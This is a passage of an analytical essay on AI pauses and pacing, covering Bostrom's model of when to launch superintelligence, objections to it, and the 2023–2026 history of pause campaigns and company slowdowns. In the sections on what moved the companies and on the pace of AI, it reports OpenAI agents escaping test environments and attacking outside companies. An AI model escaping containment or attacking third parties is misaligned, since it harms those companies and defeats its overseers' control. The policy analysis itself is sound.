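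How much this matters depends on how bad it would be never to build advanced AI. Score a good future with advanced AI as 1, a catastrophe as 0, and a future without advanced AI as v. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but has a chance q of becoming permanent. Not pausing is worth 0.8, while pausing is worth

0.9(1 − q) + vq

If v is 0, meaning that never building advanced AI is as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if q, the chance that it becomes permanent, is below 11%. If v is 0.5, q can be as high as 25%. If v is above 0.8, the pause is worthwhile even if it is certain to be permanent.

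Barnett's estimate of a 10 to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions isn't a value for q, because some of those restrictions would eventually end.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) puts v very low, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy thinks AI progress depends on cheaper chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would probably break the momentum and start an "AI winter", and restarting would be hard.

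That may well happen, but it wouldn't make the pause permanent. Cheaper chips would still drive progress in the long run, as wolajacy accepts. If their performance for a given price kept doubling every 2.5 years, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computing power after 25 years. Many people now alive would die in that time, so the delay would do great harm even though it was temporary.

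Bostrom describes another way a pause could last indefinitely. If the people in charge are neither very old nor very ill, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may later feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing. This limits how far critics can argue both that a halt could become permanent and that rivals would soon break it, since a halt that rivals soon break won't last forever.

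Campaigners can reduce the danger by saying in advance what would end a pause. Pachocki has proposed limits that would stay in place until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues think companies could game such a limit, though less easily than a requirement to make a convincing case that their model is safe. A law could also expire on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it. Legislators might renew it every time, but they would have to defend each renewal.

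### What waiting costs people now alive

Goertzel objected in 2010 that people die every day of diseases advanced AI might help cure. Bostrom's 2026 paper turns this objection into a mathematical model of when to develop superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, Bostrom assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

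(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

The next version allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. If the launch happens at time t, someone alive today can expect to live for another

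E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years on average. The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

The best time to launch is the t that makes E(t) largest. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

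(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and at once if it is already lower. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with this threshold in the last column.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Launch once risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
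| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The percentages in the first column are proportional, so a 10% fall reduces a risk of 20% to 18%. People should wait longest when safety research is moderately slow. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, they would probably die before the risk fell much.

Bostrom then adds other considerations to the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best not to wait at all. If people also value each extra year less the longer they already expect to live, the best wait rises to 1.1 years.

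The assumed death rate strongly affects the result. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy but far too many deaths in the next few years. It implies about 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.76% of the world's population. Using 0.76% in his formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6% and lengthens the wait in the same example from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correct wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years but still much longer than 8 months.

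People of different ages should also want different launch dates. Under the formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch once the risk reaches 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

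If Amodei is right about alignment, even this model supports a delay. Suppose the risk is 10% and a year of work halves it. With Bostrom's original death rate, the best wait is about 19 months.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what people want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

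Bostrom's surgery comparison makes consent a more pressing issue, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Bostrom replied to a similar objection on LessWrong that a patient can decide and still want someone to work out the risks first. That is reasonable for one patient, but everyone on Earth would undergo this operation, including those who had refused it.

In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, without endorsing it as the whole truth. Häggström had expected this defence and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to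 publish this analysis before one that includes future people.

One commenter defended the focus on people now alive, arguing that birth rates are falling, that politicians spend most of their time on present concerns, and that people in one survey didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both are right to some extent, since most people seem to care about future generations, but less than about themselves and their families. The model gives future generations no weight, so its recommended launch date is probably earlier than most people would want.

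Another commenter noticed that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch is good for everybody. If some successful launches would be terrible for most people, the case for an early launch is weaker.

### If future generations count

Someone who cares about everyone who might ever live has a different reason to hurry. The people who die during a delay are a tiny part of everyone who could exist, so the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster ends humanity first. Damon Binder weighed this background risk against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

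Suppose other disasters have a chance b of ending humanity each year, and safety research lowers the risk from AI as in Bostrom's model. Humanity is then most likely to survive both if people launch AI when its risk has fallen to b/(b + r). If b is 0.1% and the AI risk starts at 20%, the best waiting times are as follows.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Counting only people now alive | Counting future generations |
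|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |

Slow safety research is a reason to launch at once in Bostrom's model, but a reason to wait for most of a century if future generations count. These long waits depend on research lowering the risk at the same rate for decades, which is unlikely if researchers run out of things to learn from existing models. They also depend heavily on b, the yearly chance that another disaster ends humanity. If b is 1%, the best wait in the middle row falls from 29 years to 8.

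Concern for future generations can justify waiting without justifying extreme caution. Binder was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from AI. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. Barnett objects that this reasoning treats living people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation in the distant future would be as good by our standards as one we could build soon. If human values are fragile enough that we worry about AI getting them wrong, he says, they might also change for the worse during a long delay.

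### Enforcement and the concentration of power

A long halt might cause one of the disasters that b measures. Barnett and Belrose both fear that enforcing a worldwide halt would need institutions powerful enough to impose a permanent tyranny. If this risk added 0.4 percentage points to b each year, the 29-year wait would fall to 14 years.

The danger grows with time because training gets cheaper. If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many small companies and universities instead of a few giant data centres. The same fall in cost would take 25 years if governments stopped all progress in algorithms, but to do that governments would have to control what researchers study and publish.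 Barnett thinks the distrust and corruption that developed under such a regime could outlast the halt.

Supporters of a pause reply that countries already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without living under a global police state. That is a good answer for a short halt, while frontier training still needs thousands of chips, but it is less convincing for a halt of several decades, when a forbidden project might need no more equipment than an ordinary office has.

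Whether a pause improves safety also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. No government has to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up, though he notes that the lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security might move AI into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban with no such exemption would avoid that problem, but it is the most likely to become permanent and to need global surveillance.

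Continuing without a halt also concentrates power, as Karpf argues in asking why Amodei should set the industry's pace. A company that built superintelligence first might have more power than any inspectorate. Barnett shows that a long halt could be dangerous, but to show that it is more dangerous than racing, he would have to compare the chance of tyranny in both cases. He accepts that a police state would be better than a global AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence was close to showing that it was.

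### When extra time lowers the risk

Extra time makes a catastrophe less likely if four conditions hold, all of them matters of fact:

- **Dangerous AI arrives later.** This depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve during the halt, and on what secret projects and countries outside the agreement can do.
- **Safety research lowers the risk by more than the restart raises it.** Researchers can test part of this now by checking whether methods they develop on today's models still work on more capable ones.
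- **The halt ends at a sensible time.** People must be able to recognise when AI is safe enough, and whoever controls the halt must be willing to lift it. Past moratoria are only a rough guide to this.
- **Other dangers don't grow faster than the risk from AI falls.** These include war, engineered diseases and the abuse of enforcement powers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of them.

If a halt became permanent, it could still prevent an AI catastrophe, but people would lose the benefits of advanced AI. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on values. So does the choice between launching advanced AI early, which might save people now alive, and launching it later, which is safer for their descendants. Who has the right to make that choice for everyone else is not a question that experiments can answer.

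## What campaigns to stop or slow AI have achieved

The commenter who doubted in 2010 that campaigning against AI research would work had no campaigns as evidence. Since 2023 there have been enough campaigns to test the prediction. A campaign can change public opinion, the law or the pace of AI development, and it may change one without changing the others. Campaigners have also asked for quite different things.

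| Date | Who asked | What they asked for | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Pause |
| From May 2023 | PauseAI, a protest group founded in Utrecht | No training of the most powerful general systems until people can make them safe and keep them under democratic control | Pause |
| From 2024 | Stop AI, a protest group in Oakland | A ban on developing AGI | Halt |
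| October 2025 | Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Pause |
| 2026 | Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | A moratorium on building data centres | Pause |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Government help in developing ways to slow automated AI research | Preparation for pacing |
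| September 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies | Slower, coordinated progress | Pacing |
| Autumn 2026 | Team Human, led by YouTube creators | A global slowdown through international agreements | Pacing |

Except for Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, the heads of the leading companies joined in only when the request was for pacing.

### The six months after the 2023 letter

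The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't quickly agree to a pause. No government did.

In April, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms for much of the six months, but only because it already had other plans. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that OpenAI was also adding to GPT-4 in ways that Altman thought raised important safety issues. He complained that the letter had left these out.

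Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have paused. It announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, eleven weeks after the six months ended. The database *Compute-intensive models* estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-4. A training run of that size probably takes months, so some of it probably fell within the six months. Musk signed the call for a pause in 2023, but his own company, xAI, later trained Grok 3 with about 22 times as much computing power as GPT-4.

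Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concluded that the letter hadn't worked and compared the supposed pause to "a firing gun". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom". That may be true, but it is easy for an organiser to say so afterwards.

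The letter probably had more effect on public debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reports that since March the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House had called emergency meetings. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, and no big company had committed to revealing what data it trained its models on.

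Much of this activity would have happened without the letter. ChatGPT was already hugely popular, GPT-4 had just come out, and the European Union had published its first draft of the law in 2021. The letter probably helped by making extreme risks easier to talk about. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to normalise deep fears about AI. By then Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, who had asked for a six-month pause, was hoping that a British summit would slow AI down. He also hoped for American legislation in 2024, but senators were still negotiating an AI safety bill two years later.

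Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. As one of those developers, he knew how they felt but also had a reason to dislike the letter. Three years later, more than a thousand developers backed a petition about the pace of AI development, so any damage to the cause doesn't seem to have lasted.

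### Protests and the call to ban superintelligence

PauseAI and Stop AI have held street protests. Leicht wrote in 2026 that demonstrations for a pause had grown in recent months and that American lawmakers had begun to take up the idea. Police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Nobody has shown that a protest delayed a model, and this would be hard to show because a company that gave in to protesters would have little reason to admit it.

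Protest can also go badly wrong. In late 2025 one of Stop AI's leaders said a co-founder had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Stop AI feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack happened. Stop AI acted responsibly by raising the alarm, but incidents like this could easily turn AI researchers against campaigners.

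The Statement on Superintelligence, a call to halt the development of superintelligent AI, sought broad support. More than 800 technology leaders, AI experts and public figures had signed it when it came out, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Signatures later passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The signers included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right.

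No country has adopted the ban. The statement gives no way to measure "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", so a government that adopted the ban would have to decide when those conditions had been met. But the idea has reached electoral politics. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He may have taken the idea from the statement, but he also had his own reasons after that summer's incidents.

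Organised labour has also joined. The supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. This resembles the alliance Sterri and Skjelbred wanted, and it formed without the mass unemployment they thought it might need. But the declaration's stated purpose is to keep humans in charge of AI, which a teachers' union can support without wanting to stop anyone training a model.

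### The data centre bill and Team Human

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would affect AI development much more directly, because frontier training needs large data centres. Its sponsors drew support from people worried about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and extinction. But Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was still divided and inactive on AI regulation by mid-September 2026, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

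People would oppose data centres even if nobody campaigned about superintelligence. Most Americans tell pollsters they don't want one in their area, but someone who worries about noise or electricity bills may not mind one in another state. Such polls are therefore weak evidence of support for a national moratorium.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a two-sentence pledge. Signers state that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The campaign proposes tracking AI chips and setting up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

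The creators behind the pledge have more than 300 million subscribers in total. The engineer Mark Rober has the most, with 83 million. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, so the total counts some people more than once, and subscribing to a science channel doesn't imply support for a treaty. Still, no earlier AI campaign could reach so many people who don't follow AI policy.

Their reasons for signing vary. Of three creators whom Team Human quotes at length, one mentions AI models attacking a real company, another the environment and critical thinking, and the third misinformation. If AI companies polluted much less and labelled everything their models produced, the second and third might lose interest in a slowdown. The reviewer of Grace's essay also worried about losing allies in this way.

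Team Human also tells potential signers that the heads of all four leading AI companies now want a slowdown. The industry has therefore influenced the campaigners as well as being influenced by them.

### The employees' petition

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

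The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he would fight to prevent a permanent pause on AI. Another thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A more specific request would probably have lost one of these two signers.

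Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considered this vagueness a strength. His *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) also roughly counts the signatures from each company and lists staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

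These totals presumably include sales staff and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed may be higher. The signers were unusually senior, and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost nobody from Musk's company signed.

Nate Soares thought the petition played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it, and would not begin by saying that it could make commuting much better. This is a fair description of the text, but far fewer people who run AI research would have signed a petition that put the chance of extinction in its first sentence.

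OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, so it wasn't a revolt of staff against their employers. Altman didn't sign it, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI.

The petition did have some effect in Washington. A week later the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). He also said that the recent incidents showed the need for mandatory rules, so he may have wanted those rules even without the petition. Amodei also took the phrase in the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from the petition. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals the day he published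 them.

### What moved the companies

Four explanations compete for why companies that ignored the 2023 letter came to ask for slower progress three years later.

Years of advocacy are one possible explanation for the change. Amodei rejects it in his own case, since he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The timing also fits poorly, because steady persuasion should produce gradual change, and most of the change came within one summer. But advocacy had helped to fill the companies with people who were ready to act. One Google DeepMind employee who signed the petition said he had devoted his career to making AGI safe, and nearly half the signers worked at Anthropic, whose founders had always presented it as concerned with safety.

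The attack on Hugging Face fits the timing much better. On 21 July, a week before the petition came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked at least two outside companies. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). He was surprised that more people didn't feel the same. Mowshowitz, who had thought it too early to force companies to slow down, now thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix severe problems. But the attack can't explain Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, which came almost seven weeks before the disclosure.

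AI's growing part in building AI explains that call. Anthropic reported at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. The petition gives the same reason, and Amodei listed it first of the two reasons he had changed his mind. AI building its own successors also resembles the runaway self-improvement that the Singularity Institute feared and that Goertzel thought unlikely in 2010. Advocates had described the danger for years before company researchers began to see early signs of it in their own work.

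The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed the warning, pointing out that three years after the 2023 letter humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expected a disaster by 2026. But it is weak evidence about the risks of AI systems that can improve themselves, because nobody had built one in those three years.

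Karpf believes Amodei's concern is real but secondary to his business ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt testing it already does, and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. He doubts that an industry can police itself at all. He thinks outside monitors who depend on a company for their desks and perhaps their salaries are likely to end up working for it.

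Self-interest explains the content of the proposals better than their timing, and Anthropic's support better than OpenAI's, since by Karpf's account OpenAI was behind. The companies also stood to lose a lot if investors became alarmed, because about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. That summer they supported other causes that are hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days before the petition, Google and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of openly available models, which nobody can withdraw once they are public.

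The companies seem to have changed their position when they did because of the summer's events, though advocacy helped shape what they asked for. Without the campaigns of the previous three years, OpenAI would almost certainly still have tightened its security after its agents attacked another company, but more than a thousand people at rival companies would have been much less likely to agree quickly on what to ask governments for. The companies would probably have kept ignoring the signatures the campaigns collected if the summer's events hadn't happened.

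### Public opinion and election money

Campaigners often quote polls, usually without the details needed to judge them. In 2023 Aguirre said 80% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Team Human says 68% of voters back "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence". Neither gives the wording of the question or the number of people who answered.

If the second poll had 1,000 respondents, chance would usually move the result by no more than 3 percentage points, but the wording could matter much more. A single figure that combines support for a pause and a ban doesn't show how many people want each, and people may answer differently if the question mentions lost jobs or delayed medicines. It is fairly clear that many Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but much less clear how much they would give up for it or whether it would change their vote.

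Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, one of the clearest cases of employees changing what an AI company's leaders did.

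In its largest known effort, the fund spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

On the other side, the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and a new fund called Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million. Public First, which has Anthropic's backing, had just given $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. These sums were smaller than Leading the Future's, but they were growing while it was taking in little or no new money. All the figures predate the November vote.

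The spending is evidence that opposing regulation had become a risk for candidates. It does not establish Hashim's stronger conclusion that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that no amount of money could overcome this. Most of the safety money is for promoting testing and reporting rules, and a voter or donor who wants those rules may firmly oppose a halt.

### What has changed in law

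No American law limits how fast a company may develop AI. President Donald Trump rejected the September calls within two days. He described efforts to restrict AI as a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

His government has nevertheless taken some small steps. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October a body called the Super Intelligence Force had held its first meeting, asked for a report on AI risks and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. In September, world leaders at the United Nations had also called for pacing. The Future of Life Institute welcomed this but wanted practical measures.

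California, New York and Illinois have gone further, passing frontier AI laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are close to the first step of the plan Leicht prefers to a moratorium. They are also evidence against his fear that pause campaigns would ruin the chances of milder rules, at least in those states.

The companies' September statements also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

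*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July petition. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption from competition law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

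The executives had anticipated the difficulty. Altman said in July that a slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs". In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting.

The plaintiffs would normally have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and three executives praising a rival's essay may not count as one. They would also have to show harm to customers, which is difficult if the companies' models are still improving fast. Even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about the talks that pacing requires. Meanwhile, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have publicly urged the companies to work together on pacing. The companies will therefore face pressure both to cooperate and to avoid cooperating until Congress or a court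 settles what they may agree on.

### What has changed in the pace of AI

No campaign has stopped AI research so far, so the 2010 prediction has held in its narrowest sense. A year after the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the pause had not happened. Campaigners have had more success changing what people are willing to say about AI than how fast companies develop it.

The clearest delays of 2026 came from the US government rather than from campaigns. Nolan reports that the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Officials were worried that the models could be misused. The orders applied to releases, so a company can keep using a model in its own research while customers wait.

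OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face attack while it improved the security of its tests. In late September it announced a second pause in training after its agents escaped again, according to Fortune. Both pauses can be explained without a campaign, because a company that can't contain its agents has good reasons of its own to stop and repair the damage.

Campaigners have a better claim to part of the credit for Anthropic's decision in November to put off pretraining its next model. But the AI Futures Project estimates that this gained only two or three days. A campaigner who gives up two years of safety research has to gain about 1.2 days to make up for it, so the delay would offset the research given up by about two campaigners, even if they deserved all the credit.

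A binding slowdown would greatly change this calculation. If governments delayed dangerous AI by a year and campaigners deserved a tenth of the credit, their share would be about 36 days, enough to make up for 30 people giving up safety research for two years.

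## Slowing capabilities while expanding safety work

Some policies combine steering with pacing by slowing capabilities research while expanding safety work. Anthropic adopted several in November 2026. The AI Futures Project thinks one of them, postponing Anthropic's next model, delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to secure its models' weights and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve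 safety*.

As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait applies only to that research, so safety researchers could start using the model two weeks earlier.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, writes that they are all joining the safety team. TechCrunch lists security, monitoring and safeguards as well as alignment among their new areas, so some will probably work on computer security.

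The transfer could still matter more than the postponement. If a third of 100 people did safety research for two years, they would add 67 researcher-years, compared with 3 to 5 from the postponement. If they went back to their old jobs after six weeks, they would add about 4.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the chips for later stages of training. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose such a trick. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could also check for it, if they are free to publish what they find.

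OpenAI has taken similar steps. When it paused frontier training in August, it moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Deutscher, Altman and Brockman wrote a few hours after Amodei's essay came out that OpenAI had also delayed pretraining its next flagship model.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits, and thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. But he thinks AI development has reached its most dangerous period, and that companies have to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

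His argument for staying in the race depends on what he calls a Race to the Top. When a safety practice attracts recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If so, spreading them does little to make up for making everyone race faster. He also points out that a company can influence its rivals' practices from second place,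 as Amodei concedes.

One of the LessWrong commenters defended Amodei's position with a calculation. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, and Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 67% if Anthropic stays in the race and 60% if it leaves, so stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

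The difference is small enough that Mowshowitz's objection could reverse it. If Anthropic's departure let the other companies slow down a little, and this raised their chance of success from 60% to 70%, leaving would be better. The others might not slow down, though, if they are mainly racing each other. Whether Anthropic should stay therefore depends on how much its presence speeds up the rest, which nobody has measured. A slowdown that raised every company's chance of success would help whether or not Anthropic stayed.

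### How much time the measures gain

Lifland estimates how long these measures and Amodei's proposed law would delay two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. All figures in the table are medians.

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
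|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He thinks the median of 2 to 3 days for the six-week postponement is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. The two may be measuring different things. A model could come out several weeks late while dangerous capabilities are delayed by much less, if researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them in the next training run.

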